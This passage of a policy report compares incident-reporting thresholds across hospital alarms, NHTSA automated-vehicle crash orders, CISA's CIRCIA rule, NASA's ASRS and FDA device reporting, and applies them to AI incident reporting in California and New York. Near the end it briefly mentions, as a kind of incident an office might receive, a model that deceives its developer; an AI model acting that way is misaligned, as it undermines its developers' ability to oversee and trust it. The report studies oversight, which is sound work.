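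A delay could remove far more alarms. In the cardiac unit, monitors issued 6,196 alarms for a change in the heart tracing that can indicate reduced blood flow to the heart. The change has to last at least a minute to meet the clinical definition, and 91% of the alarms ended sooner. Waiting a minute before sounding the alarm would have eliminated those, but help for a patient with a real problem would also have come a minute later.

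These calculations predict fewer alarms but don't measure whether care improves. *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* measured response times before and after a program in two intensive care units. The average rose from 1.8 to 2.3 seconds in the children's unit and from 3.2 to 4.7 seconds in the adult unit, though only the adult unit's increase was statistically significant, and only on one of two tests. The analysis excluded responses slower than 20 seconds, which are the ones alarm fatigue should produce. These response times also can't show whether the program prevented harm to patients.

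Drug-alert researchers have seldom measured harm to patients. Only 5 of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed evaluated harmful drug effects. All five linked inappropriate overrides to more harmful effects, which supports the view that these overrides are dangerous but doesn't show that fewer alerts would prevent inappropriate overrides.

Sorting alerts by severity has a clearer effect on behavior. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that at one hospital, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, compared with 54.2% for warnings and 1% for the 52,146 reminders. But the mandatory alerts may have worked more by compelling prescribers than by getting their attention, and stopping a prescription does not necessarily prevent harm to a patient.

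### From bedside alarms to written reports

A nurse has seconds to respond, and each alarm interrupts other work. An official who receives written reports about an AI model has days, can sort them all before reading any, and can return to one that seemed trivial. Software can also group reports that come from one faulty cause. Grouping alarms this way would have dealt with nearly half of those checked in San Francisco. The findings about slower reaction times and unheard sounds, and the case of the 2010 death, therefore do not apply to a reporting office.

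The evidence on workload does apply to AI incident reports. Manzey and colleagues' participants kept checking an alarm that was wrong nine times in ten, and started ignoring it only when they had too much other work. That result doesn't depend on sound or on a deadline measured in seconds. An office with enough staff could probably stay attentive at a precision of 10%, but an overloaded one would have good reason to skip the kinds of report that usually turn out to be harmless, and would then miss the precursors among them.

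AI reports may be harder to check than alarms. The laboratory participants could settle any doubt in 8 or 14 seconds, which kept them from ignoring bad alarms, and a nurse can look at the patient. A written report doesn't come with a quick, conclusive check. To learn whether a model's odd behavior was a precursor, an official may need logs, further tests and the developer's help, and may still not find out.

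## Automated-car crashes and cyberattacks: how US agencies set and narrowed the trigger

Since 2021, the US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. It has estimated how long its staff take to screen the reports, and in 2025 it narrowed the trigger for filing one. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is setting a similar threshold for cyberattacks, but has to do so before any company has filed a report under it.

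### The crash-reporting order

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order in June 2021 and served it on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order covers automated driving systems (ADS) and Level 2 driver assistance systems. An ADS, such as the one in a robotaxi, does all the driving in at least some conditions. A Level 2 system, found mostly in private cars, steers and controls speed at the same time, but the driver must stay fully engaged.

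Carmakers already sent NHTSA "early warning" reports about deaths and injuries. But according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, these reports arrived only once a quarter, did not show whether the car had an automated system, and covered a death only if someone had alleged a defect.

The order uses a harm trigger with a very low threshold. A "crash" is any physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, any property damage, injury or death. The system must have been engaged at some point in the 30 seconds before the impact or during the crash, but the company doesn't have to decide whether the system was to blame. NHTSA says in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it made the definition "both broad and objective" so that companies would make fewer subjective judgments. A company can usually establish whether an airbag inflated, so it has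 less reason to file defensively than a bank that must decide what looks suspicious.

The table compares the trigger before and after the amendment that took effect on June 16, 2025. It draws on NHTSA's supporting statement and its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

| Result of the crash | Deadline before the amendment | Deadline since |
|---|---|---|
| Death, or anyone taken to hospital | 1 day | 5 days |
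| Pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 1 day if involved | 5 days if struck |
| Airbag inflates | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away, ADS | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away, Level 2 | 5 days | No report |
| Lesser damage, ADS | Monthly | Monthly, with exceptions |
| Lesser damage, Level 2 | No report | No report |

A company does not have to report a lesser ADS crash if it expects the damage to be no more than $1,000, unless the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or an object. In practice, the amendment mainly excludes minor crashes in which someone else hit the automated car.

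### What the reports were like

*Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) found 2,703 rows in NHTSA's raw data from 2021 to July 2024, for both kinds of system combined. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) found 2,668 incidents for ADS alone by August 2026, after merging reports that NHTSA had already linked. Of the 2,450 incidents within that study's scope, 828 happened before 2025 and 1,622 in the next 20 months. The monthly average rose from about 20 to about 80, even though NHTSA narrowed the trigger partway through the later period, most likely because companies put many more automated cars on the road.

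NHTSA expects 9,574 reports a year, including updates, with 4,037 about Level 2 systems and 5,537 about ADS. It says the Level 2 estimate matches what it has received under the revised order. The ADS estimate looks high because it assumes 5,425 new crashes a year, more than five times the recent rate reported in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*.

Under the original order, a car's manufacturer, its operator and the developer of its software might each have to report the same crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* reports that NHTSA's incident numbers had linked 149 groups of reports from Cruise and General Motors and 139 from Waymo and Transdev, leaving only five duplicate pairs unlinked. Researchers could therefore remove duplicates easily, but officials reading the reports as they arrived found duplicates harder to recognize. NHTSA says duplicates had little investigative value and sometimes "promoted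 confusion" when staff did not immediately realize they already knew about the crash.

The data are also uneven between companies. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page warns that a carmaker whose vehicles transmit detailed crash data may report more crashes than one that relies on hearing from customers. Consumer Reports (2026) told the agency that federal investigators had found Ford's data programs were not designed to transmit crash data. Ford learned of one fatal crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of another a month later when the investigators contacted it.

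Consumer Reports wants any company that is technically able to detect reportable crashes to be required to look for them. NHTSA kept its definition of "notice", replying that it already covers information from any source. That reply doesn't address the gap, because a company that collects no crash data has no information for the definition to cover. H.R. 9477 has the same weakness.

Even companies that report promptly fill in the form differently. For a driverless car, Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* counts either 456 or 576 driverless incidents in the same data, depending on how it treats these entries.

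The order also doesn't require companies to report how far their cars have driven. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that raw counts then reflect both how safe a system is and how much it is used, so they can't show which company's cars are safer. NHTSA accepts this and describes the order as an early-warning mechanism, not a scorecard. It says it can ask for mileage when it investigates.

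### The case for cutting, and for cutting further

Much of what the 2025 amendment removed was paperwork that reported no new crash. Companies no longer have to file a monthly report when no crash has occurred, update a report when they have nothing new to add, or repeat another company's report. NHTSA also removed form fields that it did not consider critical to safety.

NHTSA had good reason to drop the one-day deadline. Companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays to meet it, while the agency often took several days to follow up. Companies also tended to contact the agency directly about the most notable crashes, regardless of the deadline.

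NHTSA says it narrowed the trigger to keep the types of report that had most informed its investigations. After reviewing thousands of reports, it thinks minor "fender bender" crashes are less likely to provide useful information, and that dropping them lets it give more attention to severe ones. This is plausible, since the agency has read the reports, but it gives no figures for how often each type proved useful.

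NHTSA also had reasons for the changes that were unrelated to the evidence. Its chief counsel said they would help companies "spend less time on unnecessary process", according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) cites a Reuters story that a Trump transition team had recommended abolishing the reporting program.

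The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, wants NHTSA to narrow the reporting trigger much further. It would drop Level 2 systems, exclude minor damage, and shorten the window before a crash from 30 seconds to 5. It argues that the number of reports understates the work, because companies must check every crash they hear about to see whether it qualifies. From 2018 to 2022, carmakers sent NHTSA about 18,000 crash claims and notices a year on average under the older early-warning rules, although many did not involve driver assistance. One form of Level 2 assistance is now available in about half of new cars, so the number to check will grow.

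This argument also applies to AI developers, who would have to check many more flagged behaviors than they reported. A narrower trigger reduces that work only if the developer can quickly tell which behaviors fall outside it.

NHTSA refused to drop Level 2 systems from the reporting requirement, saying that reports on them had informed "numerous" investigations. It also rejected proposals to require reports of near misses and of successful interventions by the automated system, because it said they would increase the reporting burden. It did not estimate how many of these additional reports it would receive or what it might learn from them.

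### Did the volume harm NHTSA's work?

NHTSA expects an analyst to screen three-quarters of the reports in about 15 minutes each and the rest in an average of two hours each. For 9,574 reports, that comes to 6,582 hours a year, or a little over three full-time staff, at a cost of about $708,000. The estimate covers deciding whether to look further, but not the investigations that follow.

NHTSA estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on the same reports, at a cost of about $2.4 million. Those hours are nearly three times the agency's own screening time, but fewer than the 31,319 under the previous version of the order.

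NHTSA probably wasn't overwhelmed by reports, judging by these figures. They cover the narrower order, but the older one would have had to produce several times as many reports before screening needed more than a small team. The agency doesn't say why it was slow to follow up. Overload could be the reason, but so could many other things.

The clearest documented harm to NHTSA's work is confusion over duplicates, which arose because the agency received several reports about one crash. NHTSA could fix this without excluding any crashes. The other evidence mostly shows a burden on companies. Reducing that burden is a legitimate reason to narrow a rule, but it justifies losing fewer warnings than protecting the agency's attention does.

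### What the narrower trigger could miss

NHTSA has not shown publicly how many defects the reports uncovered. Its 2026 notice names none of the "numerous" investigations it mentions. In the supporting statement, where agencies are asked to explain how they have used the information, NHTSA lists general purposes and again names no case. So nobody outside the agency can tell whether every investigation opened because of reports under the original trigger would still have been opened under the 2025 one.

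The narrower wording could let some defects stay hidden for longer. Suppose a robotaxi brakes hard for a drifting plastic bag and the car behind taps its bumper, causing $600 of damage. The company no longer has to report this, because the other car struck the robotaxi. One such crash is weak evidence of a defect, but fifty could reveal a braking fault before it causes a serious pileup. If the robotaxi rolled gently into a gate, the company would still have to report the crash, whatever the damage.

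The gap is larger for Level 2 systems. If an assistance system steers a car into a ditch and it has to be towed, the carmaker doesn't have to report the crash unless an airbag inflates, someone goes to hospital, or the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist. Yet a car steering itself off the road looks much more like a precursor than a tapped bumper does.

NHTSA acknowledges that an automated car can contribute to a crash even when it is stationary. For such crashes, it relies on reports of the more severe cases, driver complaints and media stories, and companies must still report known safety defects. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that even a small collision can easily cost more than the $1,000 threshold to repair on a modern car, particularly one with ADS sensors. If that is right, NHTSA will still receive reports of most minor collisions.

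### CIRCIA: the same argument without any reports

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022. It will require organizations in critical sectors, such as energy and healthcare, to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. These requirements don't apply until CISA issues a final rule.

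CISA estimated that its proposed rule of April 2024 would cover about 316,000 entities in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). These include companies above the government's small-business size limits and some organizations, such as certain hospitals, regardless of size.

The number of reports also depends on how often covered entities have reportable incidents. If one covered entity in 100 had a reportable incident each year, CISA would receive about 3,160 reports, or roughly nine a day. If one in 20 did, it would receive about 15,800, or 43 a day. These rates are hypothetical, and the real one will depend heavily on what counts as "substantial".

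Under the proposed CIRCIA rule, an incident must actually jeopardize information or an information system, so an attack that a firewall blocks would not count. *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the incident would also have to be substantial, such as by exposing or corrupting a lot of data, making important systems unavailable, seriously affecting safety, badly disrupting operations, or involving a major breach at a third party. This harm trigger is much narrower than one that covers attempts, like the trigger in H.R. 9477.

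Even so, commenters objected that the definition would "flood CISA with low-impact reporting", according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). They also thought the proposal covered too many companies, overlapped with other rules, and demanded too much sensitive information from victims. Members of Congress were also concerned about its breadth, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*.

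The objection about overlap is the easiest to verify. Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026) notes that about 72,000 of the covered entities are defense contractors and subcontractors that already report cyber incidents to the Department of Defense. That is more than a fifth of the total. If each had to report the same attack twice, the government would gain little and might repeat NHTSA's confusion over duplicates. The proposal would exempt companies that report to another agency, but only if that agency has an information-sharing agreement with CISA.

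The argument for a broad trigger is based on what the reports are for. According to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026), Congress meant CISA to use them to send help to victims quickly, find trends across sectors, and warn others about similar attacks. An intrusion at a water company may look minor, but the same technique at a hospital and a railway in the same week suggests a campaign. If organizations only had to report serious incidents, CISA might not see the pattern until one of the attacks had done great damage.

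This argument justifies collecting some low-impact reports, but not necessarily from 316,000 entities. CISA could detect a widespread campaign from reports by a fraction of its victims. It would need broad coverage mainly to catch attacks on a few targets, and those attacks are the hardest to find among thousands of routine reports.

No company has had to report under CIRCIA yet, so there is no evidence that report volume has harmed CISA's work under it. Predictions of a flood of reports come mostly from those who would have to file them. They know how often they suffer minor incidents, so their warning deserves attention, but they would also save money if CISA believed it. The burden on them is easier to establish, because each covered company has to prepare procedures for meeting a 72-hour deadline even if it never files a report.

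CISA has moved toward the critics' position, at least in what it says. In February 2026 it invited further comments on "refining the scope and burden" of the proposal, according to Mayer Brown (2026). More than 1,200 people attended the resulting meetings in June. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as saying that "a lot of attention" has gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements.

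CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for its final rule, then its own targets of May and September 2026. It sent the rule to the White House for review on October 1, and the review was still pending on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The rule's contents are not public, so the public can't yet tell whether CISA has narrowed the definition or the list of covered entities. National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027.

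Meanwhile, CISA has improved its existing reporting form, which most organizations use voluntarily. Since November 9, its questions about attackers' methods have used terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of hacking techniques. This should help staff connect incidents that appear unrelated. It also makes a large volume of reports easier to handle without excluding any incident, since software can group thousands of reports that describe the same technique in the same words.

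### Changing a threshold after seeing reports

NHTSA could learn from experience because it started with a broad trigger and could amend its order without writing a formal regulation. It amended the order in 2021, 2023 and 2025. The 2023 version adopted some changes that companies had wanted from the start, according to Ballard Spahr (2023). CISA has spent more than four years trying to set its threshold in advance, using only predictions. If it gets the threshold wrong, it will probably need another slow rulemaking to fix it.

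The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that a reporting duty covering most new cars should go through public rulemaking rather than be imposed by NHTSA order. An AI agency with wide power to adjust its thresholds would face the same complaint, which would have some merit because companies build reporting systems around a definition and have to rebuild them when it changes.

When an agency stops requiring a category of report, it also loses evidence that could show the change was a mistake. Since June 2025, NHTSA has not required reports of most minor crashes in which another driver hit an automated car. If those crashes begin to reveal a new fault, the agency will have to learn of it some other way.

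NHTSA could still test its decision by applying the new trigger to the reports it collected from 2021 to 2025 and checking how many of the excluded reports contributed to an investigation or a recall. That would show what share of the excluded reports were useful warnings. The agency may have done something like this internally, but its published explanations contain no such count.

Changes to the trigger also make trends harder to follow. A fall in reported crashes after June 2025 could mean that cars became safer or just that fewer crashes had to be reported. NHTSA kept the 30-second window partly because a shorter one would have complicated comparisons with earlier years.

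The agency still plans to replace the order with a permanent regulation, and the trigger could widen again. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* quotes the agency as considering expanding "the scope of what incidents are reported" and requiring reports of fleet sizes and mileage. But the article describes the older trigger for ADS crashes, so these plans probably predate the 2025 amendment. In May 2026, NHTSA said adding mileage would change the program's focus and increase its burden.

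## Aviation and medical devices: sorting and bundling large numbers of harmless-event reports

NHTSA refused to collect near misses because of the burden. American aviation has collected them for fifty years and now receives more than ten times as many reports as NHTSA expects. Medical device makers must also report many malfunctions that hurt nobody. Aviation analysts read every report and then merge those about the same event, while device makers may bundle similar malfunctions before the regulator sees any of them.

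### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its way into Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks before and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots about the incident, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

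In April 1976, NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else involved in flying can submit voluntary reports. The system accepts reports of incidents and near misses but not accidents or crimes, so most reports should describe events that did no serious harm.

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 106,087 in all of 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month. NASA's September 2025 *Supporting Statement* gives an upper estimate of 126,000 a year, of which airlines forward about 107,100 from their own reporting programs.

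A contractor processes the reports for about $3 million a year, almost all of it for labor, or roughly $24 a report at the upper estimate. According to NASA's briefing, which gives no headcount, the analysts have more than 600 years of combined aviation experience. NASA (2008) gave a total of about 390 years and an average of 35.5, which implies about 11 analysts. If the average has not changed, there are now about 17.

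### One report's path through the system

Suppose a controller tells a captain to fly a holding pattern, the oval track on which aircraft wait. Her chart shows right-hand turns but the controller expects left-hand ones, so she turns the wrong way. No other aircraft is near. That evening she reports the wrong turn on NASA's website.

1. Two analysts read the report within five working days, put it in a broad category and decide how to handle it.
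2. If they see a hazard, they send an alert, without the captain's name, to an organization that can fix it. Time-critical hazards go out as alert bulletins and others as "For Your Information" notices. NASA cannot order anyone to act on either.
3. If the first officer or the controller also reported the event, analysts combine the reports into one record. NASA (2021) says this gives "a richer understanding" of what happened.
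4. Analysts choose which reports deserve full analysis. For the rest, ASRS keeps only the basic categories.
5. In a full analysis, an analyst may phone the captain with questions, then removes identifying details and codes the event in standard terms. After a further check, the record enters a public database. NASA returns the part of the form with the captain's name on it, as proof that she reported, and destroys the original.

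The briefing does not give the share of reports that receive full analysis. The Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety nonprofit, says only that ASRS kept basic data on all 219,092 reports from 2008 to 2011 and that analysts "subjectively" select a subset for the full database. NASA does publish the number of alerts.

| Period | Reports | Alerts | Reports per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1976 to 2013 | 1,140,502 | 5,880 | 194 |
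| 2014 to 2023 | 928,282 | 1,556 | 597 |
| February 2026 | 8,846 | 36 | 246 |

Until 2023, alerts did not increase as fast as reports. The additional reports may have mostly repeated hazards that NASA already knew about, or the analysts may have had less time for each one, but the totals don't show which. The latest figure looks better, but it covers only one month.

One 2023 alert concerned a holding pattern at a navigation beacon in airspace that the Chicago control center handles. The FAA confirmed that its chart for pilots and its chart for controllers showed different directions for the pattern, and said both should be correct by October 5. Until then, a pilot and a controller could each have followed their own chart correctly and expected the aircraft to be in different places. A harm trigger would have revealed the discrepancy only after an accident.

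Other alerts achieved less. One that year concerned taxi procedures at Charlotte's airport, which already knew about the problem and had traced it to a controller who gave a crew the wrong instructions. The number of alerts therefore doesn't show how many new hazards were found, and the rate of one alert per 246 reports doesn't measure the system's precision. Reports that lead to no alert can still be useful, and researchers have used them to study fatigue, icing and runway errors.

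ASRS analysts have little time for each report. In 2023, ASRS received an average of 408 reports per working day, which makes 816 readings if two analysts read each one. Seventeen analysts would each have had to read 48 reports a day, or one every ten minutes, leaving no time for phone calls, coding or alerts. Most first readings must therefore take only a few minutes. NASA's 2026 newsletter mentions only one analyst screening each report, which would halve the number of readings.

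### Immunity and a neutral recipient

The captain in the example may have broken a rule by turning the wrong way. The FAA can still find that she did, but it won't fine her or suspend her license if she meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found her in violation in the past five years.
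- She can prove that she reported the event to NASA within 10 days of it, or of when she should have known about it.

This gives pilots a selfish reason to report, and NASA encourages them with the slogan "When in Doubt, Fill it Out!" The result resembles defensive filing by banks, except that a pilot who wants protection has to describe her own mistake, which is what a safety analyst wants to know about. A bank that files defensively may have only a vague doubt about a customer to report.

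Who receives the reports also matters. The FAA enforces the rules that pilots admit to breaking, so it chose NASA, which has no power to punish anyone, to run the system as a neutral third party. NASA says that without these protections there would be a "significant loss of safety data". That is plausible, and many of the 640 public comments NASA received in 2025 praised the system's confidentiality or NASA's independence. But people who comment on a reporting system are likely to value it, and nobody has tested what would happen without the protections.

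NASA's figures complicate the argument about neutrality. If airlines forward 85% of the reports, most people who report are already willing to tell their employer's program. NASA may matter most to private pilots and others who have no such program.

### Why the counts cannot show how common a hazard is

ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a 39% fall that NASA (2021) attributes to the drop in flights during the pandemic. Like NHTSA's crash counts, the report total therefore depends on the amount of traffic as well as on safety.

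Other influences are harder to correct for. An event may produce ten reports or none. A pilot who fears a penalty has more reason to report than one who only noticed a confusing sign. If reports of wrong turns doubled, the cause could be a bad chart or an airline that had just started forwarding its reports. The FAA also warns that ASRS data reflect what people believe they saw, and that nobody investigates the reports except through the alerts.

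For the same reason, *ASRS* is better at showing that a hazard exists than whether it is growing. One accurate report was enough to get the holding pattern charts corrected, no matter how many pilots had failed to report the discrepancy.

### Medical devices that fail without hurting anyone

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, requires device makers to report any malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. FDA's *Medical Devices and Device-Led Combination Products; Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting for Manufacturers* (2024) sets out this rule. The maker normally has 30 days to report.

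Suppose a pump that delivers a heart drug stops, and a nurse restarts it before the patient is harmed. The maker must still report the failure if a repeat might well seriously harm another patient. This rule includes a test of seriousness, which the main clause of H.R. 9477 does not. The test is probably easier to apply than California's "materially increased catastrophic risk", because the maker only has to imagine one repetition of a failure it has already seen.

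The FDA receives more than two million medical device reports a year, according to its *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* page, and most concern malfunctions. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 4.4 million reports that manufacturers sent between September 2019 and December 2022. About 65% concerned malfunctions, 35% injuries and 0.3% deaths.

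### The database that doctors could not see

The FDA struggled with the volume of reports long before it reached two million. In KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, Larry Kessler, a former official, traces the problem to a rule change that followed scandals over underreporting and allowed criminal penalties for device companies. About 15 reviewers were soon receiving thousands of reports a month, many so similar that reading them one by one was "mind-numbing". This is one man's recollection, but it fits both Takáts's model of penalties and the research on unreliable alarms.

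The FDA responded with the Alternative Summary Reporting program, which let makers of devices with well-known problems ask for an exemption from reporting each problem individually. Exempt makers instead sent the agency a spreadsheet every quarter, half-year or year, which reviewers could scan for new problems or sudden increases. Makers still had to report deaths individually.

The spreadsheets did not go into MAUDE, the public database where doctors and researchers look up device failures. This mattered little at first, when the program covered only a few devices and the FDA published the list. But the program grew to 108 exemptions, and by 2019 the FDA would not provide a complete list of the devices. Makers reported about 431,000 incidents this way in 2014 and 481,000 in 2017. By the time the FDA released the data in June 2019, the total had reached 5.7 million (Lupkin, 2019, *Five things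 found in the FDA's hidden device database*).

The devices included surgical staplers, breast implants, dental implants, ventilators, pacemaker electrodes, implantable defibrillators, and balloon pumps that support circulation. Surgical staplers cut and seal tissue, and a patient can bleed to death if one fails on a major blood vessel. In 2016, nearly 10,000 stapler malfunction reports went into the hidden database. MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions that year, so anyone who searched it could see less than 1% of the total.

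Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, searched it after a stapler locked up during an appendix operation, and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

Most outsiders didn't know the public reports were incomplete. Robert Califf, who led the FDA until 2017, said he had never heard of the program, and neither had the device experts at ECRI, a nonprofit that advises hospitals on safety. Those who knew about it could request the records, but might wait up to two years for an answer. A sales representative could print out the public reports to persuade a surgeon that a device rarely failed.

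The FDA had the stapler reports all along. One of its officials wrote in a 2004 article that makers had sent more than 5,100 of them in the program's first 28 months. In *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*, Shuren, the head of the FDA's device center, defended the program as a way to spend less time on well-understood events and more on new ones.

But the FDA did not begin reviewing stapler safety until shortly after the press investigation appeared in March 2019, and in 2021 it reclassified the devices to tighten oversight. The timing suggests that public attention, rather than the spreadsheets, prompted the agency to act, although it may have had other reasons. Many of the surgeons who used staplers apparently did not know about the risk, which was "well-known" to the regulator.

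### What the FDA changed

In 2017, before the press investigation, the FDA revoked most of the exemptions and required the remaining makers to file a public "companion" report stating the number of events in each summary. It ended summary reporting for breast implants in May 2019, according to Medtech Insight's *FDA Quietly Sunsetting Summary Reporting Program For Adverse Events*. In June it revoked the exemptions of the last 13 makers and published the data from 1999 onward. Lenz (2019), in *FDA Updates MDR Program in an Effort to Increase Transparency*, notes that the FDA released the data only as compressed files, one per year, which are harder for a busy surgeon to use than a searchable database.

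Ending an exemption, like changing a trigger, also distorts trends in the public figures. Medtronic, which owns a leading maker of staplers, reported about 1,000 malfunctions or injuries involving staples in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after its exemption ended.

In 2018 the FDA also introduced a replacement, the *Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program*, which covers only malfunctions. The maker of an eligible device can file one report each quarter for each combination of brand, model and type of problem. The report describes the malfunctions and gives their number, and it goes into MAUDE. More than 5,600 types of device were eligible at the start, including some of the riskiest, such as mechanical heart valves. New types generally have to wait two years to become eligible.

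A maker in the program must still report some malfunctions individually:

- a type of malfunction that it has not reported before for that device
- a malfunction like one that already required urgent action to prevent substantial harm
- a malfunction that is the subject of certain recalls
- any malfunction for which the FDA has asked for individual reports, either from all makers of a device or from that maker alone

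If the maker later learns that a bundled malfunction seriously injured someone, it must report that case separately and reduce the count in the summary by one. The FDA ran a pilot before adopting the program and considers it as effective as individual reporting for identifying safety problems, but the agency's notice gives no measurements to support that.

### Miscounted and late reports

Other exemptions made injuries and deaths hard to count. Makers of pelvic mesh, an implant that supports organs, could file a single "injury" report covering up to 1,175 patients' injuries alleged in lawsuits. Only the FDA received the spreadsheet with the details, so someone tallying injuries in MAUDE would have counted the whole report as one injury. Makers of some heart devices filed summaries covering as many as 347 deaths at a time, based on registries that medical societies keep.

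The makers used summaries because a registry may contain no names. Without names, a company can't tell whether it has already reported a death in the registry, so individual reports could count the same patient twice. But with summaries, anyone who counted reports would undercount deaths by much more than individual reports might have overcounted them. Shuren's statement ending the alternative summary program does not mention these exemptions.

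Late reports are another problem. Everhart and colleagues compared the date a manufacturer said it learned of an event with the date the FDA received the report.

| When the FDA received the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because dates were missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

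BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, the press release for the study, says that more than 1.2 million reports missed the deadline. That figure combines roughly 600,000 reports that were demonstrably late with reports that had no valid dates, some of which were probably on time.

Makers were late with about 14% of malfunction reports and 7% of death reports, so they seem to have given some priority to the worst events. But among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those about high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those about low-risk devices. Three makers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of all late reports. This suggests that most companies can meet the deadline and that the FDA could remove much of the delay by pursuing a few of them. The researchers could not determine why reports were late or whether the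 delays harmed anyone.

In a case outside the study, Philips recalled more than 15 million breathing machines in 2021 because foam inside them was breaking down. A newspaper investigation described by MedTech Dive found that the company had accumulated thousands of reports of problems before it told the FDA.

### What a bundle saves and what it hides

Suppose a manufacturer records 1,000 malfunctions in a quarter, spread across 20 combinations of brand, model and problem. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes to read either an individual report or a summary, 1,000 reports take 250 hours, while 20 summaries, one for each combination, take 5 hours. Of the methods described so far that don't exclude any events, summarizing saves by far the most time.

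Summarizing also loses detail. Suppose batteries in one of the maker's pump models usually fail 30 times a month, but this quarter they fail 20 times in January, 20 in February and 50 in March. The summary shows the usual quarterly total of 90, and the FDA does not require it to include the date of each failure. Individual reports would have revealed the rise by the end of April. The first summary that could reveal it is due on July 31, and it will do so only if the failures continue at the higher rate.

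A single unusual case is even easier to lose. Suppose one of those 90 batteries ran down and also overheated, scorching the pump's casing. The maker should report this separately if it is a new type of malfunction, but the maker is the first to decide whether it is new. If an employee enters it under the usual code for battery problems, it will be bundled with the other 89.

ASRS runs less of this risk because its analysts merge only reports about the same event, and only after reading them. An odd detail in one report is then added to the record rather than lost in a count. But merging saves no time on the first reading, so ASRS needs a staff of experienced pilots and controllers to get through 400 reports a day. The FDA's reviewers can skip most of that work because the manufacturers have already sorted the reports, but a manufacturer has a commercial interest in finding that a failure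 is not new.

Makers must keep a file on each malfunction they bundle, so the FDA can ask for the details if a total looks wrong. Those details could help explain a rise in the total, but they are unlikely to help with the scorched casing, because nobody would have a reason to ask about a total of 90.

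## Who would read the AI reports, and how many they could handle

The offices that would read AI incident reports are much newer to the work than ASRS, and most also have other duties. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

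### The offices that receive reports

Cal OES must review every incident report from a developer but can choose whether to review reports from the public, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. The reporting section doesn't set a number of reviewers or a deadline for reading reports. The office's annual account will cover only incidents it has reviewed, so it will leave out public reports that nobody reads.

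The California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the Cal OES unit that receives the reports, also helps public bodies defend their networks. Its experience in network defense probably suits a theft of model weights better than a model that deceives its developer. Cal OES must restrict reports about internal use of models to staff with a specific need to see them. That protects sensitive information but makes it harder to borrow an expert when reports pile up.

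Matias and Zhang (2026) explain in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that New York's RAISE Act created an office called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the law. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), developers have 72 hours to report, and penalties for repeat violations reach $3 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million. DIGIT should therefore receive reports sooner than California does, but with fewer facts in them.

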